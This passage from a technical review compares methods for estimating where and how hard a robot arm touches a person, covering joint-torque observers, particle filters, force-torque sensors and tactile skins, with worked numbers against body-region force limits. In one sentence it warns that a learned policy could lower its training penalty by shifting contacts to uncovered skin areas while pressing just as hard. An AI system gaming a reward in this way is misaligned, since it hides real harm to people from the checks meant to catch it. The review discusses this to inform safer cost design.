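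Lower thresholds at the outer joints would prevent this mistake, but a model error at the wrist could then exceed its threshold and move the estimated contact outward. At least when the program calculates the force from a joint near the base, the longer assumed lever arm tends to reduce the force estimate, while missed joints tend to inflate it.

### The line of force

Once the program has the link, it can find the contact point geometrically. Haddadin and colleagues first calculate the force $f$ and moment $m$ at a known reference point on the link, such as the origin of its coordinate frame, that would produce the observed residuals. The Jacobian $J_i$ of the reference point is known, so this means solving

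$$r = J_i^{T} \begin{bmatrix} f \\ m \end{bmatrix}.$$

If the person only pushes and does not twist, the force at the reference point equals the contact force, and the moment arises only because the contact is some distance away. With $p$ as the vector from the reference point to the contact,

$$m = p \times f.$$

This equation does not fix $p$ completely, because sliding a force along its own direction leaves its moment unchanged. It fixes a line, whose closest point to the reference point is

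$$p_0 = \frac{f \times m}{\|f\|^2}.$$

The program follows this line in the direction of $f$ to the surface of the link. A line through a convex link crosses the surface twice, and the force would push on the link at one crossing and pull on it at the other. Galbally and Jorda (2018), in *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators*, choose the point where the force pushes, since an obstacle can only push the arm away.

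Haddadin and colleagues tested the method on an arm at rest by placing a 1 kg mass at six distances between 0.187 and 0.437 m from the sixth joint's axis. The location errors were 0.42 to 1.16 cm, and the estimated distances were slightly too long. The link rule alone would have identified the wrong link, because the mass was beyond joint 7 but exerted no torque about that joint's axis, so joint 6 was the last to respond. The researchers could rule out a contact between joints 6 and 7 only because the calculated distance was longer than that part of the arm.

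This method solves for the force $f$ without using the contact point, so a mistake in the link's shape shifts the estimated point but not the estimated force. The lever-arm error from the one-joint example arises when there are too few torques to solve for $f$ and $m$ separately.

### Contacts that the joints cannot resolve

Force and moment have three components each, so the method needs at least six joints between the base and the contact. On a seven-joint arm, it therefore works only for contacts on the last two links. A blow from the forearm just beyond the elbow changes the torque at only four joints. Even a pure push on a known surface has five unknowns, two for its position and three for its force, so four torques generally leave a continuous range of possible points, each with its own force. In a plane, where a force has two components and a moment has one, three joints are enough.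 Galbally and Jorda simulated a four-joint planar arm and found location errors below 1 cm and force errors below 0.5 N for contacts on the last link.

Some ambiguity remains in practice even with more joints. *Identifying External Contacts from Joint Torque Measurements on Serial Robotic Arms* (Pang, Umenberger and Tedrake) argues from a quantitative analysis that two distinct contacts are fairly likely to produce almost identical joint torques. In that case, the best possible estimate is a set of points. A contact cost needs a single force, so the designer must choose between the largest of the corresponding forces, the most probable one and an average.

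Joint torques can also miss part of the force when the robot is in a singular posture, such as with an arm fully stretched. The joints then cannot move the contact point in some direction, and the arm's structure carries any force in that direction without producing joint torque. If the contact point is known and the torques are exact, the usual least-squares solution returns only the part of the force the joints can sense, which is never larger than the whole force. For a 400 N force at 45 degrees to the directions the joints can sense, the estimate is 283 N. On the chest, this underestimate reduces the hinge cost from 120 N to 3 N.

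Such losses should be smaller when the robot hits something than when something presses on it. The power at the contact equals the power at the joints, $F^{T} v = \tau_{\text{ext}}^{T}\dot q$, where $v$ is the velocity of the contact point. If the joints are driving the arm into someone's chest, the force component along that motion must therefore appear in the joint torques. The components that don't appear are sideways to the motion, or come from a person leaning on the arm or a wheeled base pushing it forward.

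Twisting contacts violate the assumption behind the line of force. If someone grips a link and applies 100 N together with a moment of 5 N·m perpendicular to the force, the calculated line shifts by 5 cm. The force estimate is still correct if there are enough joints.

Several contacts at once cause larger force errors because their torques add. Two people who each push on the same side of a link with 100 N look like one person pushing with 200 N somewhere in between. A program that applies the 140 N limit for sustained chest contact would then count 60 N of excess force, although both touches are acceptable. If two people press on the link from opposite sides with 200 N each, the forces can cancel completely, so the measured excess is zero even though each contact exceeds the limit by 60 N.

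A second sensor can supply some of the missing equations. In *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, Grinberg and Ding (2025) mounted a force-torque sensor at the base of a two-joint leg, where it measures the force and moment through that cross-section. A planar contact on the leg has three unknowns, but the joint torques provide at most two measurements. The base sensor adds three more. With masses of 0.05 to 0.5 kg placed on the leg, typical location errors were 4 to 9 mm and force errors stayed below 0.2 N. In simulation, the location was less certain when the force ran almost parallel to the link, because the line of force then crosses the link at a shallow angle and a small error in direction moves the crossing point a long way.

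### Searching for the contact point

A program can try many contact points and calculate how well each explains the torques, instead of solving for the line of force. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2025) use the link rule to select a link and then search along its centre line. At each candidate point, their program finds the force that best matches the residuals, and it keeps the point with the smallest mismatch.

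To test the method, a person pushed, pulled and tapped a moving Franka arm. The torques predicted from the estimated forces differed from the measured ones by 0.665 N·m on average. This is weak evidence that the forces are accurate, because a wrong contact point with a matching wrong force can reproduce the torques just as well. Two numerical safeguards also tend to lower the estimated force. A damping term shrinks it, especially near singular postures, and the program caps it at a preset maximum. These safeguards suit the method's original purpose, which was to let a robot change its path in response to a push. For a contact cost, the maximum would have to be well above the hardest expected blow.

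A particle filter extends the search to the whole surface and uses past estimates as well as the current torques. Manuelli and Tedrake, in *Localizing External Contact Using Proprioceptive Sensors*, introduced the contact particle filter and demonstrated it on a simulated Atlas humanoid. Each particle is a guess at the contact point. At every time step, the filter moves each particle a short random distance and finds the pushing force that best explains the torques from there. It then gives a particle at point $x$ the weight

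$$w(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\alpha \min_{F} \|\hat\tau_{\text{ext}} - J(x)^{T}F\|^2\right),$$

where $\hat\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is the estimated external torque and the number $\alpha$ sets how heavily the filter penalizes a poor fit. Finally, it draws a new set of particles at random in proportion to these weights, so good guesses multiply and poor ones disappear.

This last step can also eliminate good guesses. Suppose two separate regions of the arm explain the torques equally well. Each random draw shifts a few particles from one region to the other by chance. Once a region has none left, short random moves rarely bring particles back across the poorly fitting surface in between. *Mixture of Flow Matching and Particle Filter for Proprioception-Based Online Contact Estimation* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which points on links 1 and 2 fit the same measurement. In separate runs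 of a standard filter, all the particles ended up on a single link. A tight cluster of particles therefore doesn't prove that the filter has found the right point.

Galbally and Jorda observed a different failure for a contact on their arm's second link. There were too few joints to determine the contact's location, so the particles moved back and forth along the link and the force estimate changed with them. A contact cost based on this estimate would fluctuate even if the person pressed steadily.

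A second contact can also make the estimated location of the first one wrong, because the torque estimate is filtered and changes gradually. At first, the existing particles can often fit the change by drifting away from the first contact. By the time the mismatch is large enough for the particle filter to add a second set, the first set may already be in the wrong place.

### ContactFlowFilter

Han and Kim's ContactFlowFilter addresses these failures by adding new guesses from a neural network. They used a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm with joint torque sensors and a six-axis force-torque sensor under its base. A momentum observer estimates the seven external joint torques. To get the external part of the base measurement, the program subtracts the forces and moments that the arm's own motion would cause. This gives 13 measurements for estimating five unknowns with one contact or ten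 with two. The base sensor matters most for contacts on the inner links, because those contacts affect few joints.

The network uses flow matching, a method for generating samples from a learned distribution. During training, it sees points on a straight path between random noise $z_0$ and a correct contact location $z_1$:

$$z_s = (1-s)\,z_0 + s\,z_1, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The network learns to predict the velocity $z_1 - z_0$ from $z_s$, $s$ and the robot's measurements. To generate a guess, the program starts from new noise and follows the predicted velocity. Different starting noise can lead to different parts of the arm, so the network can represent several plausible contacts at once. Two steps are enough because the paths are nearly straight. In a simulated comparison with two contacts, the guess closest to the truth was off by 0.72 cm on average. A common diffusion method, whose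 paths are curved, was off by 6.13 cm after two steps.

Each guess is a pair of points that should coincide for a single contact and separate for two, so the guesses also indicate the number of contacts. At each time step, the filter combines particles from the previous step with 64 points from the network, then draws 100 particles for each contact from the combined set. It gives more weight to network points near the previous estimate. It adds a second contact only if the current particles fit the measurements poorly and the network's points are widely spread.

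The estimated number of contacts was wrong at some point in 0.75 percent of 2,000 simulated trials, compared with 16.5 percent for a standard particle filter. These figures exclude the short delay after each change, which averaged 3 ms when a second contact began and 27 ms when it ended. The remaining failures mostly involved pairs of contacts on adjacent links, which can look like a single force between them.

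The researchers then tested the method on the real arm in 200 trials across 20 postures. They pressed a tool against the arm at one point and then at a second, while recording the true locations and forces. The paper's headline location errors are 0.36 cm for one contact and 0.88 cm for two. These are the errors of the particle nearest to the true contact, and a robot in use cannot identify that particle. The errors of the particle with the highest weight are more relevant to a contact cost. The table compares both kinds of error with the results of the contact particle filter and of an earlier filter by Han and Kim that explores neighbouring links at random.

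| Method | Contacts | Location error, nearest particle (cm) | Location error, highest weight (cm) | Force error, highest weight (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactFlowFilter | 1 | 0.36 | 1.62 | 2.62 |
| ContactFlowFilter | 2 | 0.88 | 2.90 | 6.82 |
| Contact particle filter | 1 | 1.36 | 2.88 | 3.86 |
| Contact particle filter | 2 | 5.49 | 7.13 | 10.66 |
| Random exploration | 1 | 0.77 | 2.99 | 6.17 |
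| Random exploration | 2 | 2.44 | 4.51 | 8.98 |

ContactFlowFilter has the smallest errors throughout, but a second contact more than doubles its force error. The force errors are magnitudes, so they don't show whether the estimates were usually too high or too low, which matters as much for a contact cost as the size of the error.

ContactFlowFilter's main loop takes 0.69 ms for one contact and 2.69 ms for two. Its network runs separately and needs about 2.6 ms for each new set of guesses. The researchers' version of the contact particle filter took 34 ms for one contact and 69 ms for two, so a 38 ms blow would end after about one update. ContactFlowFilter handles at most two contacts, which must be on different links.

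### Learning the location from recorded touches

In *UniTac*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict the contact point directly from joint angles and torques, without a physical model or a base sensor. A person collected the training data by touching marked points on a stationary robot in many postures. This took 12 minutes for ten points on a Franka arm and two and a half hours for 104 points on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The average location error was 8.0 cm on the arm and 7.2 cm on Spot. The network can make about 2,000 predictions per second on a graphics card.

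All the arm data came from the same ten points, so the 8.0 cm figure does not measure accuracy between them. The method assumes a single contact and does not estimate its force. A program could calculate the force from the predicted location and the joint torques, but location errors would then affect the force estimate. In the one-joint example, with a true force of 100 N at 0.3 m, an error of 8 cm along the arm gives 79 N if the predicted point is too far from the joint and 136 N if it is too close. ContactFlowFilter's error of 1.62 cm would give 95 or 106 N. Equal location errors in both directions therefore raise the average force estimate slightly, although individual estimates can be too low.

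UniTac is accurate enough for the interactions that Fu and colleagues demonstrate, such as touching different parts of the arm to select a block. It is less suitable for a contact cost, partly because of the force and partly because the program may also need the point on the arm to work out which part of the person was touched. With an error of 8 cm, the program can mistake a hand for the chest behind it.

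### From deliberate touches to brief impacts

Most of these location tests used resting masses or deliberate touches. Song and colleagues included taps but did not directly measure force or location. Haddadin and colleagues did not report the location error for their impact on the dummy's head. None of these experiments therefore shows how accurately a robot can locate a 38 ms blow and estimate its force at the same time.

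The observer's filtering is now a bigger obstacle than computing time, since ContactFlowFilter's main loop could run about 55 times during the blow. Filtering affects the estimated location less than the estimated force. If the observer's gains are equal and the contact point, force direction and posture are steady, filtering shrinks all residuals by the same proportion. The line of force depends only on the ratios between residuals, so it remains correct. A robot could therefore locate the blow to the chest accurately but underestimate its peak force.

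Fixed thresholds can make the link rule choose the wrong link, because a brief contact produces smaller residuals than a sustained one. Suppose the 400 N blow acts along a line 1.5 cm from the elbow axis, so that the elbow briefly carries 6 N·m. At a gain of 50 per second, the elbow's residual peaks at 3.7 N·m, below the 4 N·m threshold, so the link rule assigns the blow to a link nearer the base. A sustained press with the same force would exceed the threshold, so a test with slow touches would not reveal the error.

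A base sensor may cause a different mismatch, because its signal does not pass through the momentum observer and can respond to a blow sooner than the joint residuals do. Unless the program aligns the two signals, a method like ContactFlowFilter would combine measurements from different stages of the impact. Locating the contact is also difficult as a blow ends, because the arm continues to vibrate. In the dummy test, the joint torque oscillated after contact ended, and a program that searched for a contact point then would be fitting the vibration.

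The training data are another reason for caution. Han and Kim trained their network on simulated forces of 10 to 25 N, recorded after the robot had settled. The blow to the chest is 16 times as strong as the largest of these and does not settle. The particle filter can still evaluate the network's guesses with the physical model, but this helps only if some of them are close to the true contact. Galbally and Jorda simulated their arm falling onto an object, and the estimated force briefly peaked at impact. They attribute this peak to the observer failing to follow the sudden change in motion, so an impact can also produce errors beyond those expected from smooth filtering alone.

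Short blows would be the hardest contacts for UniTac to locate if it ran at the rate of its training recordings. Fu and colleagues recorded the Franka arm 30 times per second, so a 38 ms blow would span one or two readings. They also smooth the network's output by giving each new prediction a weight of one tenth. With one prediction per reading, the smoothed location would move at most a fifth of the way from the "no contact" output to the touched point before the blow ended.

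Unlike an emergency stop, a training program can wait until the contact is over. The observer preserves time integrals, so the program can integrate the residuals over the whole event and, if the posture barely changes, apply the line-of-force method to the totals. This would give the contact point and the impulse, which is the force integrated over time, provided the joints provide enough information to determine both.

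For the blow to the chest, the impulse is about 9.7 N·s. A constant model error of 5 N over a tenth of a second would change this by only 0.5 N·s. But calculating the peak force also requires the duration of the contact, which filtering obscures. If the program assumes the correct 38 ms and a half-sine pulse, it obtains 400 N. If it assumes 57 ms, it obtains 267 N, which is below the 280 N limit.

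## Force-torque sensors and tactile skins

Force-torque sensors and tactile skins measure contact force more directly than joint torques do. A force-torque sensor measures the whole load at one cross-section of the robot, while a tactile skin measures pressure at many points on its surface.

A force-torque sensor contains an elastic element that bends and twists slightly under load. Strain gauges turn this deformation into electrical signals, as Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Physical Interaction*, a survey of robots that learn from force and touch. Each direction of force or torque produces a different combination of signals, and a calibration converts the combination into three forces and three torques.

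### Wrist and base sensors

A wrist sensor measures the load from the tool or hand beyond it. It detects the force when the tool strikes someone's chest, but not when the forearm does, because that force enters the arm between the sensor and the base. The tool may jolt as the arm slows down, but a program that corrects for the tool's inertia removes that signal too. A training program with only a wrist sensor would therefore not penalize a 400 N blow from the forearm, and the policy would get no training signal to keep the robot's elbow away from people.

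A sensor between the arm and its mounting measures contacts anywhere on the arm, but not on a cart or platform underneath. It also measures the weight of every link and the forces that accelerate the links, which can hide a contact. For example, if a uniform bar swings freely about a hinge at one end, a blow two thirds of the way from the hinge to the tip puts no sideways force on the hinge, because the whole force goes into slowing the bar. Blows on either side of that point push the hinge in opposite directions. The same effect can occur in a multi-joint robot arm, so the raw force at the base during an impact may be much smaller than the contact force or even point in the opposite direction.

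### Subtracting the tool's weight and inertia

A wrist sensor has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the tool lies between the sensor and the contact. Let $m_t$ be the tool's mass, $a$ the acceleration of its centre of mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ the force that the arm exerts on the tool through the sensor. Without contact, $f = m_t(a - g)$, the relation that *Wrench-Aware Admittance Control for Unknown-Payload Manipulation* (2026) uses to identify an unfamiliar load. If a person exerts a force $F_c$ on the tool, Newton's second law gives

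$$F_c = m_t(a - g) - f.$$

The force on the person has the same size and the opposite direction.

The weight is the easier part to subtract. An operator holds the arm still in several orientations, so that $a = 0$ and only the direction of gravity relative to the sensor changes. A least-squares fit then separates the tool's weight from the sensor's zero offset, which is its reading under no load. Subtracting the weight also requires knowing how the sensor is mounted on the arm and how the arm's base is tilted. *Real-Time Non-Contact Force Compensation for Wrist-Mounted Force/Torque Sensors in Haptic-Enabled Robotic Surgery* (2026) reports that the zero offset can drift over time, which makes a one-time calibration less accurate. Resetting the zero before each episode helps, as long as nobody is touching the tool. A 50 N push during the reset would make later readings wrong by 50 N.

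Inertia has little effect on the force estimate in ordinary motion. To account for it, the program needs the distance from the sensor to the tool's centre of mass, because a turning tool accelerates even when the wrist stays in place. But for a 1 kg tool turning at a steady 3 rad/s, a 5 cm error in this distance changes the estimated force by less than half a newton.

An impact produces much larger accelerations. Suppose the arm strikes the chest with a tool that accounts for 1 kg of its 4 kg effective mass. At the peak, the 400 N contact force slows the arm at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Slowing the tool takes 100 N, so the sensor measures only 300 N. A program that subtracts the tool's weight but ignores its inertia calculates a hinge cost of 20 N instead of 120 N. If the tool accounts for 1.2 kg, the sensor measures 280 N and the hinge cost is zero. Correcting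 this requires the acceleration at the moment of the peak. If the acceleration estimate is half the true value, the program recovers only 350 N with the 1 kg tool.

*Compliance for Free* (2026) describes an arm that estimates force from joint torques. The arm identifies the tool's weight, then records the remaining error while moving without contact. This error changes slowly with the arm's posture and speed. Correcting for it works only near the recorded motions, so the researchers kept the elbow in the same posture and restricted the working space. A policy that explores new postures would soon leave that range.

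### Redundant sensors on the SARA arm

SARA is a seven-joint research arm from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, that records positions and forces together while a person guides it by hand. It has one six-axis force-torque sensor at the base, another at the wrist and four joint torque sensors in between, for 16 signals in total. In *Collision Detection, Identification, and Localization on the DLR SARA Robot* (2021), Iskandar, Eiberger and colleagues used this redundancy to separate contacts and correct for inertia without measuring acceleration.

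The conventional correction for inertial forces uses the residual of a momentum observer to help estimate the joint accelerations. A model then uses these accelerations to calculate the inertial forces at each force-torque sensor. Because the residual lags behind the external torque, the estimated accelerations are briefly wrong whenever a contact changes, and the inertia matrix spreads the error from one joint to others.

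Iskandar and colleagues treat each force-torque sensor as a locked joint with six directions of motion. The sensor readings enter an enlarged momentum equation alongside the joint torques. This equation contains no acceleration, so their observer can estimate the external force and torque at each sensor directly. They simulated an external torque with an amplitude of 10 N·m at the fifth joint while the arm moved. The conventional method produced false forces and torques at the base and the wrist, and these errors changed with posture. The new observer's errors were close to zero, although a real arm would still have errors because the model of it is imperfect.

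The program can now separate a contact on the tool from one on the rest of the arm. It subtracts the external force and moment at the wrist from those at the base and attributes the remainder to the links in between. If the robot presses a sponge onto a table while its forearm strikes someone's chest, the subtraction removes the table's force and leaves the chest's force on the forearm. The program then finds the contact point from the line of force, as it would with joint torques.

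The base sensor also helps with contacts near the base and with singular postures, where joint torques alone are not enough to estimate the force. In the earlier example of a 400 N force at 45 degrees, it can recover the full 400 N instead of 283 N.

Two simultaneous contacts on the links between the sensors can still cancel each other out. The observer runs 8,000 times per second on SARA, but with a gain of 50 per second it would measure the 400 N blow as about 245 N. The real-robot experiments used hand contacts below 50 N, so they do not show how well the arm measures a hard impact. *Intrinsic Sense of Touch for Intuitive Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Iskandar, Albu-Schäffer and Dietrich, 2024) later used the same sensing arrangement to follow a touch as it moved across the arm's surface, without a tactile skin.

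### From taxel readings to force

A tactile skin consists of sensing cells called taxels. In a piezoresistive taxel, pressure changes the electrical resistance of a thin film. In a capacitive taxel, pressure squeezes two conducting layers closer together, which changes their capacitance. The program needs a calibration to convert either signal to a force in newtons.

Jang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *WT-UMI*, describe each step for piezoresistive sensors that either a person or a Unitree G1 humanoid can wear. The program first subtracts each taxel's reading under no load. It then ignores every taxel below a threshold $\theta$, which the researchers chose from recordings without contact, and adds up the remaining readings $X_i$:

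$$A = \sum_{X_i > \theta} X_i.$$

To relate this sum to force, the researchers pressed on the palm sensor with known forces between 0 and 25 N. The readings rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so they fitted the curve

$$A = c_1\left(1 - e^{-c_2 f}\right) + c_3,$$

where $f$ is the force and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. Solving for the force gives

$$f = -\frac{1}{c_2}\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{A - c_3}{c_1}\right).$$

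A final linear correction adjusts the scale and zero point, and the program limits the result to between 0 and 20 N.

High forces are hard to measure because the curve flattens. If $c_2$ were 0.15 per newton, the slope at 20 N would be only 5 percent of the slope at zero, and the same noise in $A$ would cause a force error 20 times larger than at zero.

The threshold removes noise, but it also removes real force when a contact spreads thinly over many taxels. Adding the readings before converting them to force causes another error if individual taxels level off under load, because a force on a few taxels then produces a smaller sum than the same force spread over many. A calibration curve from a broad contact will therefore underestimate the force of a narrow one, which is more dangerous because its pressure is higher.

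*Whole-body Multi-contact Motion Control for Humanoid Robots Based on Distributed Tactile Sensors* (Murooka, Fukumitsu and colleagues, 2024) describes a humanoid, RHP Kaleido, with flexible tactile skin about 5 mm thick. The skin has 21 cells on one forearm and 75 on the thighs. The program converts each cell's reading to force, multiplies it by the direction perpendicular to the cell's surface, and adds the resulting vectors. For the conversion, the researchers fitted a straight line to readings from a force gauge. When the robot leaned on its forearm with about 160 N, the measured force differed considerably from the target. The researchers attribute this partly to movement of the table under the contact and partly to the skin's nonlinear response. If a skin's response levels off, a straight line fitted to light loads will underestimate heavy ones.

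A calibration may also fail to carry over from one sensor patch to another. In *WT-UMI*, only the palm sensors have a force calibration. The chest and forearms carry different sensors, which the robot uses to locate contacts and infer how it is interacting with an object or person. The robot can therefore detect that its forearm touched someone, but it can't measure how much force it applied. Applying the palm's calibration curve to the forearm would give an estimate in newtons, with no evidence that it was correct.

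Patches of the same design may give different readings because of their mounting, wear or covering. If a patch reads 20 percent too low, the 400 N blow registers as 320 N and the hinge penalty falls from 120 N to 40 N. At 30 percent too low, the penalty is zero. To catch such errors, a designer would have to apply known forces to every patch in its final position on the robot.

### Pressure and contact area

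A skin can also measure pressure, which force-torque sensors and joint torques cannot. Dividing a taxel's force by its area gives the average pressure over that taxel. The pressure limits apply to local peaks, so the average over a large taxel can miss a violation.

In *TACTIC*, Madan, Xie and colleagues (2026) cover parts of a Kinova arm with 22 square piezoresistive pads. The robot uses the whole arm to turn a life-size manikin onto its side and lift its legs. Each pad gives one force value for its whole 25.8 cm² area. If a hard edge pressed on someone's breastbone with 130 N over 1 cm², the pressure would be 130 N/cm², above the quasi-static limit of 120 N/cm². A program that averaged the force over the pad would calculate only 5 N/cm² and miss the excess pressure, and the force itself would be below the 140 N limit.

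Smaller taxels help if the program can identify which ones are in contact. Murooka and colleagues estimate the contact area as the smallest rectangle that contains all active taxels. This suits their goal of keeping a humanoid balanced, but it tends to overestimate the area and therefore underestimate the pressure. For a circular contact, the rectangle is 27 percent too large even if the taxels are infinitely small. They also found that the skin's proximity sensors gave a steadier contact area than its touch sensors, though a surface close to the skin may not be pressing on it.

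### Gaps, sideways forces and drift

Most skins have gaps between their taxels, so summing the taxel forces leaves out any force that falls in the gaps. Andrade Chavez, Kangro and colleagues (2017), in *Contact Force and Joint Torque Estimation Using Skin*, measured this loss on an iCub humanoid's lower leg, which has 380 capacitive taxels. They loaded the leg with known masses of 0.5 to 3 kg, and the sums were 5 to 23 percent too low. For the 3 kg mass, which weighs 29.4 N, the sum was 22.6 N.

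The researchers then estimated the pressure in the gaps by interpolating between neighbouring taxels, which brought the errors to between −6 and +7 percent. If a simple sum missed 23 percent of the force of the blow to the chest, the measured force would be about 307 N and the hinge cost would be 27 N.

Interpolation cannot estimate contact where there are no taxels nearby. In *TACTIC*, contacts can occur on uncovered parts of the arm, and *WT-UMI* covers only the palms, forearms and chest. A policy trained on skin measurements could reduce its training penalty by moving contacts to uncovered areas, even if it presses equally hard there.

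The pads in *TACTIC* can also split one force into several smaller ones. The robot's planner squares the amount by which each pad's force exceeds a safety threshold, then averages these penalties. Under the same rule with the chest limit of 280 N, a 400 N contact shared equally by two pads would count as two forces of 200 N and receive no penalty. Averaging also lets a light touch elsewhere halve the penalty for a single violation. To apply a force limit to a person's chest, the program has to add all the forces on the chest before subtracting the limit.

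None of these three skins measures shear, the part of the force that runs along the surface. If a 400 N force meets the skin at 30 degrees from perpendicular, the skin measures only the perpendicular part, 346 N, and the hinge penalty falls from 120 N to 66 N. Andrade Chavez and colleagues found a related error on the iCub's leg. When they tilted the force 15 degrees from perpendicular, the knee torque calculated from the skin was 11 percent lower than the value from a force-torque sensor.

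Drift can raise or lower a reading. The iCub method does not correct for changes in temperature. *TACTIC* resets each pad's zero before an interaction, but only if recent readings have been stable, which prevents a reset while contact is changing. A steady press could also pass this test, and the program would then subtract it from later readings.

### Saturation below the limit

A sensor saturates when more force no longer increases its reading. The bare palm sensor in *WT-UMI* saturates near 20 N. A soft gel pad extends this range, but the program still caps the result at 20 N. This is enough for holding a ball or pillow, but far too low for measuring forces against the contact limits. Forces of 25 N and 400 N are both recorded as 20 N, so the measured excess over the chest limit is zero for both.

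When a sensor that saturates at 20 N reads 20 N, the reading is censored: the true force is at least 20 N, but could be much higher. More data cannot correct the error, because every harder contact gives the same reading. If a sensor saturates at a force $S$ and the force limit is $L$, the largest possible hinge cost is $\max(0, S - L)$. When $S$ is below $L$, the hinge and indicator costs are always zero. A linear cost still penalizes contact but stops rising at $S$, so with the 20 N sensor the policy receives the same penalty for a 25 N touch as for a 400 N blow.

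Saturation distorts the cost less when it occurs above the force limit. With a sensor that saturates at 300 N, the indicator cost for the chest is still correct, but the hinge cost can't exceed 20 N and is the same for all blows above 300 N. A training program can flag saturated readings and replace them with the highest expected force. This works if saturation is rare, but with a sensor that saturates at 20 N, it would heavily penalize many harmless touches.

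Pressure limits are even harder to check. The iCub's taxels can measure up to 180 kPa, or 18 N/cm², but are calibrated only up to 5 N/cm². Both figures are far below the breastbone's pressure limit, so this skin cannot measure pressures above that limit. It can measure a force above 280 N only if the contact covers at least 16 cm², or at least 56 cm² to stay within the calibrated range.

A program can also cap a sensor's reading below what the sensor could measure. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026), a robot arm moves away when someone presses on one of its ten AIRSKIN pads, which are closed shells with an air pressure sensor inside each. The program converts the rise in air pressure to a response between 0 and 1, and any rise above 20 hPa gives 1. This cap suits a reflex, which only needs to be strong enough, but a contact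 cost based on the same output would be the same for all contacts above 20 hPa.

### How padding changes the force

Soft sensors and covers also change the force they are meant to measure. In the impact model, a pad and the person's tissue act as two springs in series. Their combined stiffness $k$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k_{\text{pad}}} + \frac{1}{k_{\text{tissue}}}.$$

A pad as stiff as the chest (25 N/mm) halves the combined stiffness to 12.5 N/mm. At the same speed and effective mass, the peak force falls from about 400 N to 284 N, and the contact lasts 54 ms instead of 38 ms. The true hinge cost drops from 120 N to 4 N. Because the contact lasts longer, a momentum observer with a gain of 50 per second would capture about 71 percent of the peak, compared with 61 percent without the pad.

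The pad has to compress by about 11 mm to achieve this. The gel pad in *WT-UMI* and Kaleido's skin are both only 5 mm thick, so a blow of this strength would compress either one fully, and the force would then rise more steeply.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested AIRSKIN on real arms. In one set of impacts with a UR10e, the skin lowered average peak forces by 4 to 40 percent, depending on pad type and test conditions. Using the pads to trigger a stop did not lower the first, transient peak any further, because the robot could not react quickly enough. The reduction in that peak therefore came from cushioning.

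Removing or replacing the padding after training changes both the true cost of the same movements and the sensor's calibration. In *WT-UMI*, the bare sensor responds more strongly to light forces than the sensor with the gel pad, so applying the calibration curve for the gel pad to the bare sensor would overestimate the force of a light touch.

### Comparing the sensors

The table compares the four kinds of sensing, including results from the joint torque experiments described earlier. The force ranges for the wrist and base sensors cover the forces in the SARA experiments, but the sensors may be able to measure more. The range for joint torques comes from a detection threshold of 9 N·m and a maximum joint torque of 180 N·m, for a contact half a metre from the joint's axis.

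| | Joint torques | Wrist sensor | Base sensor | Tactile skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contacts that load a joint: Haddadin and colleagues | Tool or hand: Shan and colleagues | Whole arm: Iskandar and colleagues | Covered patches only: Madan and colleagues |
| Location accuracy | 0.4–1.2 cm near the end of the arm: Haddadin and colleagues | A line of force through the tool: Iskandar and colleagues | 0.4–0.9 cm on a two-joint leg, with joint torques: Grinberg and Ding | One 5 cm pad: Madan and colleagues |
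| Force range | About 18–360 N: calculated from Haddadin and colleagues | Tested below 50 N: Iskandar and colleagues | Tested below 50 N: Iskandar and colleagues | Up to 20 N on a palm: Jang and colleagues; about 160 N on a forearm: Murooka and colleagues |
| Bandwidth | About 4–12 Hz after filtering: calculated from Haddadin and colleagues | 8,000 updates per second, then limited by the observer's gain: Iskandar and colleagues | Same as the wrist sensor: Iskandar and colleagues | 25 readings per second: Babayeva and colleagues; 100 per second: Madan and colleagues |
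| Usual direction of error | Too low for short blows: Haddadin and colleagues | Too low in impacts if the program ignores the tool's inertia: calculated from *Wrench-Aware Admittance Control for Unknown-Payload Manipulation* | Either direction if the inertia correction is wrong: Iskandar and colleagues | Too low because of gaps: Andrade Chavez and colleagues; too low above saturation: Jang and colleagues |

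## Deciding which part of the person was touched

A steady press of 100 N loads the robot the same way whether it is on a person's chest or face, but it is 40 N below the limit for the chest and 35 N above the limit for the face. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) notes that cameras provide information about people that is difficult or impossible to infer from joint and force sensing alone.

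An impact gives a little more information about which body part was touched than a press does, because its duration depends on the part's stiffness and mass. In the spring model, the 4 kg arm's impact at 1.33 m/s lasts 38 ms on the chest, 17 ms on the face and 18 ms on the lower arm. Even with a perfect force sensor, a robot could hardly distinguish the face from the lower arm by duration, although the lower arm's transient limit is almost five times as high. If the person stands still, the peak forces differ, at about 530 N on the face and 310 N on the lower arm. But if the person swings the lower arm toward the robot at about 1 m/s, its peak force also reaches 530 N.

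A dense tactile skin also records the shape of the contact. In *Pressure distribution classification and segmentation of human hands*, Albini and Cannata (2020) turned readings from a robot's forearm into flat pressure images and trained a neural network to recognize hands. They collected 1,710 images of hand contacts from 90 people and 1,820 images of other contacts, about a third from body parts such as torsos, arms and backs and the rest from objects. On people absent from the training data, the network missed 3.1 percent of the hands and mistook 1.3 percent of the other contacts for hands. On a robot part with a different shape, its accuracy fell below 53 percent, and retraining raised it above 93 percent. The labels "hand" and "not a hand" are too coarse for a contact cost, because the second would cover both the face and the lower arm.

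### From camera images to a label

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops a robot arm before it can hit someone. The system already performs most of the steps needed for a contact cost.

A neural network first marks 13 body joints, called keypoints, in the images from two cameras and estimates the uncertainty of each position. Each image only shows that a joint lies somewhere along a line of sight, so the program calculates the 3D point that best fits both lines. A depth camera, which measures the distance to the surface at each pixel, can replace the second viewpoint, as it did in the researchers' trials with a real robot.

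These positions are in the camera's coordinates. The program converts a point $p_C$ to the robot's coordinates with

$$p_R = R\,p_C + t,$$

where the rotation $R$ and the shift $t$ describe how the camera sits relative to the robot's base. An operator determines both in advance by calibrating the camera.

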